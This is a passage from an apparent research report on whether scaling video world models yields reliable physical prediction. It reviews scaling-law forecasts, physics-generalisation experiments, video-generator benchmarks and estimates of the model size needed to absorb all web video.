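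That is less impressive next to the improvement the researchers expected. The 1.1-billion model had reached 0.0828 after 10 million clips, so the forecast implied an improvement of 0.0075. The larger model improved by 0.0047, about 63% of that, despite seeing 20% more clips. Besnier and colleagues say this was probably because training became unstable at this size and they had to cut the learning rate (how far the parameters move at each step) to a tenth. Developers who train much larger models may face more unexpected problems of this kind, which a law fitted to small models can't account for.

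Another experiment tested whether the amount of footage was limiting the models' accuracy. Each run trained a model with 135 million parameters on 12.5 million clips, drawn from smaller and smaller parts of the collection. Cutting the footage from 5,500 hours to 55 raised the error only from 0.0939 to 0.0980, even though the model then saw every clip about 200 times. According to the law for model size, making the model about 40% smaller would have raised the error by a similar amount. The error rose sharply only at 5.5 hours, when the model saw each clip nearly 2,000 times.

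One possible explanation is that a diffusion model is trained with different random noise each time a clip is repeated, so the repeats are not identical training examples. Another is that a model with 135 million parameters is too small to make use of 5,500 hours of footage. The second explanation would support the argument that model size is the obstacle. The researchers expect new footage to matter more for larger models trained for longer, but they didn't repeat the experiment with a larger model.

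The result also provides little evidence about rare events. The test footage came from the same mix of countries and ordinary journeys as the training footage, so the average error mostly reflects ordinary driving. A model could predict collisions very badly without much effect on that average.

Larger models produced more coherent video. In one five-second example, the 1.1-billion-parameter model's scene broke down after about 2.5 seconds, while the 9-billion-parameter model's held together throughout. Control improved much less: after further training to follow a given path, the smaller model's clips strayed from the real path by an average of 3.92 metres and the larger model's by 3.84. The software that estimated these paths is imprecise, and the test deliberately included many unusual manoeuvres, but an error of nearly 4 metres is still far beyond the roughly 10 cm that a self-driving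 car can usually tolerate.

### When lower error does not mean better predictions

A model can have a low average error and still get important facts wrong. *Scaling Video Generation for Reasoning* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with a task in which every prediction is either right or wrong. The models start from a solved 2 × 2 × 2 Rubik's Cube and a list of nine turns, and must generate a video of those turns. The camera shows only three faces, so a sticker can disappear round the back and return several turns later, and the model has to keep track of it while it is hidden.

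They trained models of seven sizes, from 20 million to about 1 billion parameters, on up to 8 million simulated videos, each used once. They then checked the 12 visible stickers after every turn in 100 new videos, and counted a frame as correct only if all 12 had the right colour.

The models learned to draw a convincing cube long before they learned to place its colours correctly. After 1.5 million videos, the 1-billion-parameter model had a lower error on the training objective than the 70-million-parameter model, but it got only 3.67% of frames right, while the smaller model got 41.00%. With more training, the larger model overtook the smaller one, reaching 83.7% at 2.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

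Two differences between the training error and the accuracy help explain the mismatch. The training error covers the whole picture, in which the sticker colours are only one part. The researchers also measured it with the real earlier frames as input, while the accuracy comes from rollouts, in which mistakes carry over. This second problem affects RoboJEPA's error less, because Zholus and colleagues measured it on rollouts. The large model may also have started slowly because all sizes used the same learning rate, which the researchers had chosen in trials with a 35-million-parameter model.

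The network's design mattered as much as its size. Three versions with about 95 million parameters each, trained on the same million videos, scored 3.67%, 24.33% and 37.22%. They differed only in whether they had many narrow layers or a few wide ones. A scaling law fitted to the narrow version would have looked far more discouraging.

Guo and colleagues then estimated how much compute a model would need to get 98% of frames right. They fitted a power law to the share of wrong frames, with no irreducible error:

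1 − accuracy = A × C^(−α)

The exponent α was 0.22 when fitted to the middle third of the best results, ordered by compute, and 1.06 when fitted to the final third. The estimated compute for 98% accuracy was 3.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the middle third and 2.0 × 10²¹ FLOP from the final third, a difference of about 18,000 times. For getting all nine frames of a video right 98% of the time, the estimates were 1.2 × 10³⁴ and 2.2 × 10²² FLOP, respectively.

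These figures are meant as illustrations, not budgets. The gap between them widens at higher reliability. If the same two curves continued to 99.99% of frames, which allows one failure in 10,000, they would give about 3 × 10²³ and 10³⁶ FLOP. The lower figure is about three times the compute of RoboJEPA's largest run, while the higher one is beyond the reach of any planned computer.

The cube experiments also show that hidden information makes the task much harder. Another model, trained on videos that showed all six faces, got 93.4% of frames right, compared with 34.7% for the same model with three. Even with three faces, a small network of 2.8 million parameters could follow 20 turns almost perfectly if it received the colours as symbols instead of video. The rules of the cube are therefore easy to learn, and the difficulty lies in tracking its state through pixels.

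Giving the model real frames also improved its accuracy. After 5 million videos, the largest model got the ninth frame right in 10% of its rollouts, and in 45% when it received the real video up to the start of that turn. A robot gets the same benefit from looking again after each action.

A change to the training signal saved even more compute. The researchers trained a 20-million-parameter model to predict the sticker colours as well as the video, and to use those colour predictions to guide the picture. Its accuracy rose from 31.1% to 67.3% with the same number of videos. A 550-million-parameter model without the colour predictions used about 30 times the compute to reach 67.1%. The method requires a complete list of what matters in the scene, which is easy to make for a cube but much harder for a kitchen.

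### How far the laws have been extended

Zholus et al. and Besnier et al. each tested their forecast by training a larger model, but they measured prediction error, and the larger models were less than ten times the size of those used in the fit. Guo et al. instead forecast accuracy, which is closer to what a robot needs, but did not train a model large enough to test the forecast. The compute increases for the cube are relative to the run that reached 83.7%.

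| Study | Range of the fit | Extended to | Increase | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zholus and colleagues, second-order law | 22 million to 2 billion parameters | 4 and 8 billion parameters | Up to 4 times the size | Average miss of 0.0006 on DROID and 0.0014 on RoboCasa |
| Besnier and colleagues, compute law | 1.6 million to 1.1 billion parameters | 9 billion parameters | 8 times the size | Missed by 3.6%, with 63% of the expected improvement |
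| Guo and colleagues, single frames | Final third of best results | 98% of frames correct | About 8 times the compute | Untested |
| Guo and colleagues, single frames | Middle third of best results | 98% of frames correct | About 130,000 times the compute | Untested |
| Guo and colleagues, whole videos | Final third of best results | 98% of videos fully correct | About 80 times the compute | Untested |
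| Guo and colleagues, whole videos | Middle third of best results | 98% of videos fully correct | About 5 × 10¹³ times the compute | Untested |

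## Whether more scale teaches physical laws

These scaling laws measure error on footage that resembles the training footage. RoboJEPA's test scenes were new, but its training data included other recordings from DROID, the source of one of its two test sets. A robot in an unfamiliar kitchen will eventually encounter a pan that is heavier, or a tray that slides faster, than any in its training data. An estimate of the data needed assumes that a model with low error on familiar scenes will also predict these cases correctly.

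A model that had learned conservation of momentum would get them right, because the law holds for every pan at every speed. *Can World Simulators Reason?* (2025) credits video generators with "impressive implicit learning of physical principles" from training on huge collections of video, but it states this as background and doesn't test it. A survey, *World Models* (2026), concludes instead that generators have learned statistical regularities, such as that objects usually fall, and that nothing in them enforces physical laws.

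### Familiar, out-of-range and recombined scenes

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, tested whether more scale teaches physical laws. They used simulated videos, so they knew exactly what each model was trained on. The videos showed three simple scenes: a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding, and a ball falling in a curve. They trained diffusion models from scratch, with 22.5 million, 89.5 million and 310 million parameters, on 30,000, 300,000 or 3 million videos. Each model received three frames, which is enough to work out a ball's speed, and generated the rest of a 32-frame clip. The researchers measured the balls' speeds in the generated clip and compared them with the simulator's.

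Larger models and datasets reduced the error on new clips from the same range of speeds and sizes as the training clips. For the ball at constant speed, the error fell from 0.022 with the smallest model and dataset to 0.012 with the largest. Measuring speeds in the simulator's own videos gives an error of 0.010, so there was almost no room left to improve.

The task was to keep a ball moving at a constant speed. When the balls were faster, slower, larger or smaller than any in the training data, the same 310-million-parameter model had an error of 0.427, about 36 times its error on balls within the training range. More data and larger models brought no consistent improvement. The error of an 89.5-million-parameter model went from 0.433 to 0.328 to 0.358 as the dataset grew from 30,000 to 3 million videos, and a model with 456 million parameters did no better.

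Kang and colleagues also tested new combinations of familiar objects, which are closer to what a household robot encounters. They used PHYRE, a simulator in which balls, bars, jars and other objects fall and collide. Each scene contained a red ball and four of eight types of object, which gave 70 possible combinations, or templates. They kept ten templates for testing and trained models on 6, 30 or 60 of the others, with 100,000 videos of each. People judged whether each generated clip looked physically wrong.

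| Parameters | Templates in training | Wrong clips, familiar templates | Wrong clips, new templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 456 million | 6 | 3% | 67% |
| 456 million | 30 | 3% | 18% |
| 456 million | 60 | 2% | 10% |
| 89.5 million | 60 | 3% | 24% |

Every run had the same number of training steps, so the improvement came from a wider set of videos rather than longer training. Model size also mattered. The two models trained on 60 templates performed almost equally well on familiar templates, but the smaller one failed more than twice as often on new ones. Testing only on familiar templates would have missed most of the benefit of the larger model.

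Together, the six templates in the smallest training set included every pair of object types, but the model trained on them still got two-thirds of the new groups of four wrong.

### Signs that the models copy examples

Kang and colleagues think their models match a new case to the closest training example instead of applying a rule. In one experiment, they trained a model on balls with speeds of 1.0 to 1.25 and 3.75 to 4.0, but none in between. Given a ball at an intermediate speed, the model tended to speed it up or slow it down towards the speeds in its training data. When the researchers narrowed the gap, most of the errors disappeared. In the collision experiments, models similarly did well on combinations of speeds that had training examples all around them, but badly on those outside the region the examples covered.

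In another experiment, the researchers trained one model on videos of fast balls moving from left to right, and another on the same videos plus their mirror images. They then showed both models slow balls moving to the right. The model trained without mirror images made the balls too fast. The model trained with them sometimes made a ball turn round and go left, which is harder to explain as ordinary inaccuracy. This probably happened because a mirrored video was the closest match in its training data.

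They also trained a model on red balls and blue squares, then gave it frames of a blue ball. The ball turned into a blue square immediately after those frames. A red square likewise became a ball, and shapes changed this way in all 1,400 test cases. The researchers paired other properties in the same way and found that the models preserved colour most strongly, then size, then speed, and shape least.

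The models can still combine parts of different training videos. One model was trained on videos of a red ball bouncing off a wall while a blue square stood still, and of a blue square sliding past a stationary red ball. It correctly generated a video of both moving at once. So "copying" here means reusing fragments of examples, which can produce scenes that no training video contains.

The main objection to the out-of-range test is that it is very hard for a network trained only on a narrow range of examples. Nothing in videos of balls at speeds between 1 and 4 shows that a ball at speed 6 will behave in the same way, and real objects often don't. A slow ball on a carpet stops, while a fast one may bounce. A person who finds the test easy has seen many other things move. Web video also covers a far wider range of speeds and sizes, so more test cases would fall within the range of a generator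 trained on it. Kang and colleagues avoided such pretraining to control what their models had already learned, and their largest model is much smaller than a commercial generator.

### A model of orbits that did not recover gravity

A model can also be accurate because it has found a shortcut that works for one task only. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, illustrate this with Kepler and Newton. Kepler could predict the planets' positions from the shape of their orbits. Newton explained those orbits with a law of force, which also applied to problems that Kepler's geometry could not solve:

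F = G m₁m₂/r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, or 20 billion tokens. The network received the positions of the sun and planets at regular intervals and learned to predict the next ones. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position in solar systems that were not in the training data.

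To find out whether the network used anything like Newton's law, they continued its training on a new task:

1. They gave it the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits in our own solar system, and had it predict the force at the rest. The predictions were poor.
2. They trained it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems.
3. They ran a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, a method called symbolic regression, on the network's predictions.
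4. They repeated the search on five different samples of solar systems.

The search returned five different formulas, none of them Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The same search found the right law every time when it was applied to a simpler method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities instead of what the network had learned.

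In a more general test, Vafa and colleagues made 100 small datasets, each based on a different simple function of the true masses, positions and velocities. They retrained the network on each dataset and compared its predictions for other orbits. If the network's knowledge were organised around those quantities, it should give similar predictions for physically similar orbits. Instead, it often gave different predictions for similar orbits and similar predictions for very different ones.

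One objection to this test is that part of the answer was missing from the data. In the main simulation, a planet's mass has no effect on its path, so no network could learn the mass from the positions. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) raises a related problem for video. Absolute momentum and kinetic energy can be impossible to determine from a video unless the researchers design the scenes to prevent this. For example, a collision looks the same on film if every mass is doubled.

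Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this objection by training a second network on pairs of bodies with more comparable masses, where both visibly move. They also made the task easier by giving the network two answers from each orbit and asking for the rest. The resulting formula was F ∝ m₁/eʳ. The force now weakens with distance, as it should, but the formula is still wrong and omits the second mass.

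The coordinates may also have been too coarse. The researchers divided each axis into 7,000 steps over a span of 100 times the distance from the Earth to the sun. From one week to the next, the sun's pull changes the Earth's weekly movement by only about one step. For a planet ten times as far from the sun, the change is a hundredth of a step. The network could still work out the force from the whole orbit, but it hardly needs the force to predict the next position.

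Symbolic regression will fit some formula to any set of bad predictions, so the strange formulas show that the predicted forces were wrong, but not that the network calculates cosines. The experiment also used only one size of network, so it can't show whether a larger one would do better.

A robot needs only good predictions, not a formula, as long as its task stays the same. When the task changes, knowledge of the underlying structure can be useful. Vafa and colleagues found that networks trained on the board game Othello adapted better to new questions about the board when their knowledge was organised around the position of the pieces. Most of the networks had learned something cruder. Their original training had required only legal moves, and when the researchers had them reconstruct the board, the networks often got pieces wrong but still had the right set of legal next moves.

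### Larger video generators

Generators trained on real video give a more direct test of size, although researchers have less control over their training data. *PhyWorldBench* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used 1,050 text prompts covering 50 kinds of physical event. For each prompt, annotators listed the objects, the event and the physical effects that should appear. Three people watched each generated clip, which passed the physics test only if it showed every effect on the list.

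NVIDIA's Cosmos passed 21.8% of the time with 7 billion parameters and 24.1% with 14 billion. When a clip also had to show the right objects and event, the rates were 17.8% and 18.4%. These differences are small enough to be chance, although Gu and colleagues conclude that scaling brings clear gains. With 1,050 clips from each model, two equally good models would score within 3.6 percentage points of each other in 19 comparisons out of 20. On prompts that combine several physical principles, the smaller model did slightly better on the stricter test (18.5% against 18.2%).

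A generated video can also look physically correct because the prompt describes what should happen. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that a generated apple may fall only because the prompt included the fall. In PhyWorldBench, adding the physical consequences to the prompt raised the success rate of all seven open models tested, for example from 15.9% to 19.8% for Tencent's Hunyuan.

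Video generators still often get sudden changes wrong. In one clip, a glass falls off a table and lands intact. Across 12 generators, only 22.1% of clips showed an abrupt change correctly, compared with 42.1% for gentler versions of the same prompts. The stronger generators often left out difficult motion. Among 50 failed clips from Pika 2.0, which had the highest overall score, 34% showed a still or nearly still scene where something should have moved, compared with 4% for LTX-Video, the weakest generator.

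Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2026), in *Principia*, reduce the ambiguity by putting two objects in each scene. A single block sliding down a ramp is hard to judge, since nobody can see how much friction there is. Its acceleration is

a = g(sin θ − μ cos θ)

where θ is the angle of the ramp and μ the coefficient of friction. Mass does not appear in the formula, so a light block and a heavy one on the same ramp must arrive together, whatever the friction. In the inertia test, a solid and a hollow cylinder of equal mass and radius roll down a ramp. The solid one should win, in about 87% of the other's time if the hollow one has thin walls. In the momentum test, two balls roll down a ramp into two blocks, and the ball released from higher up must push its block further. In another version, the blocks have different masses and the heavier one must travel less far.

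The generators received a text prompt and the first frame of a real recording. For most tests, the score is

S = 1 − |F₁ − F₂| / (|F₁| + |F₂|)

where F₁ and F₂ are two measurements that should be equal, such as the arrival times of the blocks. A perfect match scores 1. If one block takes twice as long as the other, the score is 0.67. The momentum score is simply the share of scenes in which the right block goes further.

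| Generator | Friction | Inertia | Momentum | Average of all eight tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos 2.5, 2 billion parameters | 0.078 | 0.044 | 0.074 | 0.148 |
| Cosmos 2.5, 14 billion | 0.319 | 0.171 | 0.015 | 0.199 |
| Wan 2.2, 5 billion | 0.307 | 0.470 | 0.067 | 0.205 |
| Wan 2.2, 14 billion | 0.709 | 0.729 | 0.017 | 0.419 |
| Veo 3.1 | 0.387 | 0.669 | 0.000 | 0.379 |
| Gemini Omni | 0.852 | 0.784 | 0.054 | 0.409 |

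These scores don't support *Principia*'s broad finding that a larger network is no more physically consistent. The average score rose with size in both families, and doubled for Wan. The larger model scored higher in 12 of the 16 comparisons between a small and a large model on a single test. But the results also show that the benefit is uneven and that size is only one influence. The 5-billion-parameter Wan slightly outscored a Cosmos model almost three times as large.

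On momentum, larger models did worse than smaller ones, whose scores were already very low. Guessing which block goes further would be right about half the time, but no generator exceeded 8%. The generators probably failed to produce a proper collision at all, rather than getting its strength wrong. Some of the low scores on friction suggest a similar failure. A score of 0.078 would require one block to take more than 20 times as long as the other, so in many clips a block probably never reached the bottom.

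As with Physics-IQ, good looks did not indicate good physics. All six generators scored around 0.8 on VBench, a standard test of visual quality.

### Models that judge video

*Principia* also tests vision-language models, which take in pictures or video and answer in text. The models had to pass or fail real and simulated clips, some of which broke the physical rule being tested.

Google's Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the correct answer 66.1% of the time, and the other three models were close to chance. Alibaba's Qwen scored 54.1% with 4 billion parameters and 50.0% with 32 billion. Thozhiyoor and colleagues suggest that the problem is the design of such models rather than their size, but one pair of models that both scored near chance is weak evidence for this.

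The result is also weak evidence about world models. A vision-language model can fail this test because it watches too few frames to time an arrival, or because it tends to treat what it sees as real. Gu and colleagues found that such models often explained away impossible events in generated clips, and judged physics better once told that the clips were generated. Neither problem would stop a network from predicting how a block slides. The generator scores are the relevant ones for the question of scale, and they mostly rose.

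### Thin coverage or the wrong objective

One explanation for all these failures is that the training data covers too few rare cases. The PHYRE results support this, since errors on new combinations fell from 67% to 10% as the training set covered more combinations. RoboJEPA learned to push objects only with more compute, which also suggests that some failures are temporary. If this explanation is right, more data will keep helping as long as it is varied, and models will handle an unfamiliar case easily once they have trained on enough similar ones.

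But the amount of data needed could be enormous, because real scenes vary in many ways at once, including speed, weight, friction, lighting and camera angle. Suppose a scene has 100 such properties that vary independently, and training covers 99% of the values of each. Only about 37% of new scenes (0.99^100) would then fall within the training range on every property.

The number of combinations grows even faster. Eight types of object make 70 groups of four, but 100 types make 3.9 million. Covering 43% of those groups, as in the 30-template run, with 100,000 videos each would take about 170 billion videos, 12 times the number on YouTube in Epoch AI's 2024 count. This estimate is probably far too pessimistic, because many kitchen objects behave alike and most never touch. But it shows why Kang and colleagues recommend increasing the variety of the training videos before increasing their number.

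The other explanation is that the training objective doesn't favour laws. Training rewards a low error on the training data, and within the range of that data, a network can score as well by looking up similar cases as by applying the law. The orbit results suggest this explanation, because the network was not short of data by the standards of language models. It had about 180 distinct tokens per parameter, nine times the 20-token rule, and it trained on them 25 times. If this explanation is right, more footage of the same kind will lower the measured error, but no amount of it will make predictions dependable outside the familiar range.

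A different kind of training might then need far less data. Vafa and colleagues cite earlier research in which a network with Newton's laws of motion built in did recover the law of gravity from orbits. *Programmatic Video Prediction Using Large Language Models* (2025) reports that its method, given 10 or 100 videos, beat Kang and colleagues' models outside the training range, though those models had trained on up to 3 million videos. But the language model it used had presumably already been trained on plenty of text about physics, and bouncing balls are much easier to describe in a program than a crumpling bag.

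Recordings of actions could help too. *Autonomous Video Generation for Self-Evolving World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model should also test its own predictions and learn from the results. The paper proposes ways to measure this but reports no experiment.

Both explanations could be true, but they matter in different situations. A household robot will mostly be surprised by new arrangements of ordinary things, where wider data coverage and larger models have measurably helped. For a high-speed crash or an unusually heavy load, the training data may contain nothing as fast or as heavy, so low error on everyday footage is weak evidence that a model will predict the outcome correctly. Researchers could separate the explanations by withholding a range of speeds or weights from a very large model's training data and testing its predictions in that range. Kang and colleagues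 ran this test only on models of up to 456 million parameters.

The explanations also lead to different estimates of model size. Newton's law fits on one line, so a network that found such laws might not need to be very large. A network that relies on similar cases needs enough parameters to store them, and it will need more to cover a more varied world.

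## How large the model would have to be

Web video contains an enormous number of cases to store. This is the intuition behind the argument that the data for a reliable physical world model already exists and that the obstacle is model size. Step by step, the argument runs:

1. The web holds roughly a quadrillion tokens of video, enough to cover most everyday physical events.
2. A model can make full use of that much data only if its size grows in proportion.
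3. In the proportion that works for text, it would need tens of trillions of parameters.
4. Today's world models are thousands of times smaller, so they can absorb only a small part of the video.

Amit Jain, chief executive of the video-generation company Luma AI, says in Pulse 2.0's *Luma AI* that he wants to build systems that can learn from "a quadrillion tokens of information" in video, images, audio and language. Luma AI's *AGI is multimodal and reality is the dataset of AGI* says the company is planning a 2-gigawatt computing cluster to train such models, and TheWrap's *Luma AI CEO Sees First Film 'Significantly Aided by AI'* links the cluster to the company's work on world models. Fortune (2026) reports that a world model takes far more computing power to train than today's language models, because it has to process high-resolution video as well as words. None of these sources gives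 a parameter count.

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* comes closer, though it covers AI models in general. It pairs its range of 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens with training runs of 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. Dividing the compute by six times the number of tokens gives models of about 25 trillion to 1.7 quadrillion parameters. No one appears to have worked through the whole argument for a physical world model, so the following estimate is this report's own.

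### The 68-trillion-parameter estimate

The calculation starts with the 1,350 trillion tokens that Villalobos and colleagues estimated for all video on the web. At 20 tokens per parameter,

N = (1.35 × 10¹⁵) / 20 ≈ 6.8 × 10¹³, or about 68 trillion parameters

C ≈ 6ND ≈ 5.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP

Many developers keep the size of their language models secret, but Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 in 2025 with about 1 trillion parameters, and Meta reported nearly 2 trillion for Llama 4 Behemoth the same year. The model in the calculation would be 68 times as large as Kimi K2. It would also be about 8,400 times as large as the biggest RoboJEPA model, which has 8 billion parameters, and 4,800 times as large as Cosmos 2.5, which has 14 billion. Training it would take almost 6 million times as much compute as RoboJEPA's largest run.

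The estimate assumes that the model trains on every token once and uses all its parameters for each token. It also assumes that about 10 tokens are enough to describe a second of video and that the ratio for text holds for video. The table shows estimates with some of these assumptions changed. "Usable video" means the 111 million hours that would remain if 4% of web video passed filters like NVIDIA's.

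| Assumption | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 1,350 trillion | 20 | 68 trillion | 5.5 × 10²⁹ |
| Ten times fewer tokens | 135 trillion | 20 | 6.8 trillion | 5.5 × 10²⁷ |
| Ten times more tokens per parameter | 1,350 trillion | 200 | 6.8 trillion | 5.5 × 10²⁸ |
| Both changes | 135 trillion | 200 | 0.68 trillion | 5.5 × 10²⁶ |
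| Jain's quadrillion tokens | 1,000 trillion | 20 | 50 trillion | 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Usable video at 22 tokens a second | 9 trillion | 20 | 0.45 trillion | 2.4 × 10²⁵ |
| Usable video at 10,800 tokens a second | 4,300 trillion | 20 | 215 trillion | 5.5 × 10³⁰ |

Cutting the tokens to a tenth reduces the compute to a hundredth, because the model shrinks along with the data. Raising the ratio of tokens to parameters to 200 reduces the compute only to a tenth, because the smaller model still trains on all the data. With both changes, the model is smaller than Kimi K2.

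The last two rows use the same footage. At Epoch AI's central guess of 22 tokens a second, the footage would require a model about half the size of Kimi K2. With one of NVIDIA's tokenizers, it would require one more than 200 times as large. It therefore doesn't follow that a world model must be larger than a language model unless it is also established how to count the tokens in video.

### The right ratio for video

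It is also unclear whether a scaling rule measured on text applies to video. According to *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), clear scaling laws exist only for how a model's error depends on its size and the amount of training data, when the model is trained and tested on the same fixed source. Text, web video and footage from a robot's camera are three different sources.

*Summer-22B* (2026) describes a video generator trained on about 500 billion tokens. If the name refers to 22 billion parameters, that is about 23 tokens per parameter, which is close to the rule for text models.

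A scaling law fitted to Tencent's video generator suggests a much smaller model. In *HunyuanVideo* (2024), the best model size grows as C^0.36 and the best number of tokens as C^0.63, where C is compute, so the number of tokens per parameter rises with compute. For the generator's 13 billion parameters, the fit gives about 920 billion tokens, or 71 per parameter. Extended to 1,350 trillion tokens, it gives about 0.9 trillion parameters, or nearly 1,600 tokens per parameter.

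This extends the fit to about 100,000 times the compute that the fit implies for the 13-billion-parameter model. The fit also covers only the first stage of training, before the developers moved to higher resolutions, and its token counts come from their own tokenizer.

Other fits instead imply a larger model. Pearce and colleagues found that at 540 tokens per frame, the best number of tokens per parameter falls as compute grows. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, found the same for short clips of web video, where the best model size grew as compute to the power of 0.71. Extended to 1,350 trillion tokens, their fit gives about 2 × 10¹⁹ parameters, 350,000 times the starting estimate.

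The figure of 68 trillion is little more than an illustration, because the two video fits differ by a factor of more than 20 million for the same number of tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues later also showed that the text version of this rule had favoured models that were too large.

### Why large models might be necessary

*A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) gives a theoretical reason to expect very large models. It depends on the data's intrinsic dimension, d, the number of independent quantities that distinguish one example from another. If a fixed camera photographs the same upright cup on an empty table, each photograph may have a million pixels, but only the cup's position (two numbers) and rotation (one number) change, so d is 3. A moving hand, a second cup or changing light would each increase d.

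The theory works as follows:

1. Picture every possible example as a point in a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1.
2. The network divides the cube into small regions of width s. Filling the cube takes about s^(−d) regions, and each region uses some of the parameters, so N is proportional to s^(−d).
3. Within each region, the network approximates the correct answer with a straight line (or its equivalent in d dimensions). The correct answer curves slightly, so the approximation misses by an amount proportional to s².
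4. The squared error is then proportional to s⁴. Since s is proportional to N^(−1/d),

L ∝ N^(−4/d)

Halving this error requires a model 2^(d/4) times as large, which is 32 times at d = 20 and about 1,000 times at d = 40.

A robot's tolerance is measured in centimetres rather than squared centimetres, which raises the number of parameters needed. Halving the typical error in centimetres means cutting the squared error to a quarter, which takes 2^(d/2) times as many parameters, or about 1,000 times as many at d = 20 and a million times as many at d = 40. A model with 8 billion parameters would have to grow to about 8 trillion in the first case and 8 quadrillion in the second.

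These figures are closer to a worst case than a forecast, because the error can fall faster if the problem has a simple structure. Sharma and Kaplan tested this with a nine-input function that added together two separate parts, one with three inputs and the other with six. The error fell about as fast as it would have for a function with six inputs. The same advantage could apply to objects that never touch, because a network can predict each one separately, but not to objects that collide.

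The formula worked well in experiments on functions with 2 to 19 inputs and on small image classifiers, but it fit text much less closely. For text, the measured rate of improvement corresponded to a d of about 53, while measuring d directly inside a language model gave at least 90. *A Neural Scaling Law from Lottery Ticket Ensembling* (2023) gives a simple example that doesn't follow the formula.

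Nobody has a reliable value of d for video of the physical world. The usual way to estimate d is to compare each example's distance to its nearest neighbour with its distance to the next nearest. Sharma and Kaplan found this method fairly accurate up to about 20 dimensions, but above that it usually gives too low a value. A measured scaling exponent α can instead give a lower bound, since α should be at least 4/d and so d should be at least 4/α.

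| Data | α for model size | 4/α | Growth in parameters that halves the reducible error | Source of α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, assuming no irreducible error | 0.070 | 57 | 20,000 times | Henighan and colleagues |
| Text, with an irreducible error | 0.348 | 11.5 | 7 times | Besiroglu and colleagues |
| Images of 8 × 8 pixels | 0.24 | 17 | 18 times | Henighan and colleagues |
| Images of 32 × 32 pixels | 0.13 | 31 | 207 times | Henighan and colleagues |
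| Web video of 64 × 64 pixels | 0.24 | 17 | 18 times | Henighan and colleagues |
| Driving video | 0.2125 | 19 | 26 times | Besnier and colleagues |

The two rows for text show how fragile this method is. Much of the difference between 57 and 11.5 probably comes from whether the fitted formula includes an irreducible error, a choice that has nothing to do with the complexity of language.

The values of 17 and 19 for video are probably too low for a household robot. Henighan and colleagues used only about 100 hours of video at very low resolution. For still images, 4/α almost doubled between 8 × 8 and 32 × 32 pixels, so sharper video may also have a higher value. Besnier and colleagues used sharper video, but all of it shows roads from the front of a car.

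The size needed also depends on the range of situations the model must cover. Sharma and Kaplan measured a dimension of about 7 within a single passage of text, compared with at least 90 across different passages. An hour of film in one kitchen may likewise have a much lower dimension than film of every kitchen. A robot that always works in the same warehouse might therefore need a far smaller model than one that has to work anywhere.

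### Whether a model must absorb all the video

The estimate of 68 trillion parameters also assumes that a developer with 1,350 trillion tokens has to train on all of them at the compute-optimal ratio. But the 20-token rule only describes how to divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and data. It sets no minimum size for a model trained on a given amount of data. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* compares model size and data to a camera's aperture and exposure time, since a photographer can get a good picture with a wide aperture and a short exposure or the other way round.

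The formula that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted to text gives an idea of how much higher a smaller model's error would be. The errors it predicts are only illustrative, because the model sizes and token counts used here are far outside the range of their data.

| Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 trillion | 1,350 trillion | 5.5 × 10²⁹ | 1.831 |
| 1 trillion | 1,350 trillion | 8.1 × 10²⁷ | 1.856 |
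| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 1.878 |

The first row uses more than 4,000 times as much compute as the last to lower the total error by 2.5%, but that reduction removes more than three-quarters of the reducible error. The smaller model loses little if the remaining error in a world model is mostly about the grain of the table top, but it lacks much of what a robot needs if that error is mostly about collisions and other rare events.

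Henighan and colleagues found some evidence that the last small reductions in error matter. When they further trained their image generators to classify pictures, larger models kept classifying better, even at sizes where the error in generating images had almost levelled off. In another experiment, they tested models on maths problems harder than those in training. Larger models did better, but only by as much as their better results on problems like those in training would predict.

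A developer can also leave out much of the video because it is repetitive. Besnier and colleagues lost little accuracy when they cut their driving footage by 99%, although they tried this only with a small model. V-JEPA 2, the predecessor of the encoder in RoboJEPA, was trained on over a million hours of internet video, about 0.04% of the 2.8 billion hours in Epoch AI's estimate.

A varied mixture of data can also improve a model more than a larger amount of one kind. The Decoder reports an experiment by Tong and colleagues in which a model trained on 20 billion tokens of questions and answers about pictures, plus 80 billion tokens from another source, beat a model trained on 100 billion tokens of the questions and answers alone. This was true whether the other source was video, captioned images or plain text.

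A model trained on recordings that include actions runs out of data before it becomes very large. Zholus and colleagues were already close to that point at 8 billion parameters. The argument for trillions of parameters therefore applies only to web video, which lacks the action data a robot needs.

The case for a larger model is stronger if the model must cope with any combination of objects. In the PHYRE tests by Kang and colleagues, a larger model helped mainly with new combinations. The larger of the two models had only 456 million parameters, so the result supports larger models but doesn't suggest that trillions of parameters are necessary.

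### Predicting less of the scene

Much of the demand for size comes from trying to predict every pixel. Henighan and colleagues measured how much information about a picture a model still fails to predict, in units called nats (one nat is about 1.4 bits). Suppose a nearly perfect model may miss 5 nats per picture or clip. Their fits then give these sizes:

| What the model predicts | Parameters |
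|---|---|
| Picture of 8 × 8 pixels | 0.3 billion |
| Picture of 16 × 16 pixels | 2.4 trillion |
| Picture of 32 × 32 pixels | 2 × 10²³ |
| 16-frame clip of 64 × 64 pixels, compressed to 4,096 tokens | 5 × 10¹⁶ |

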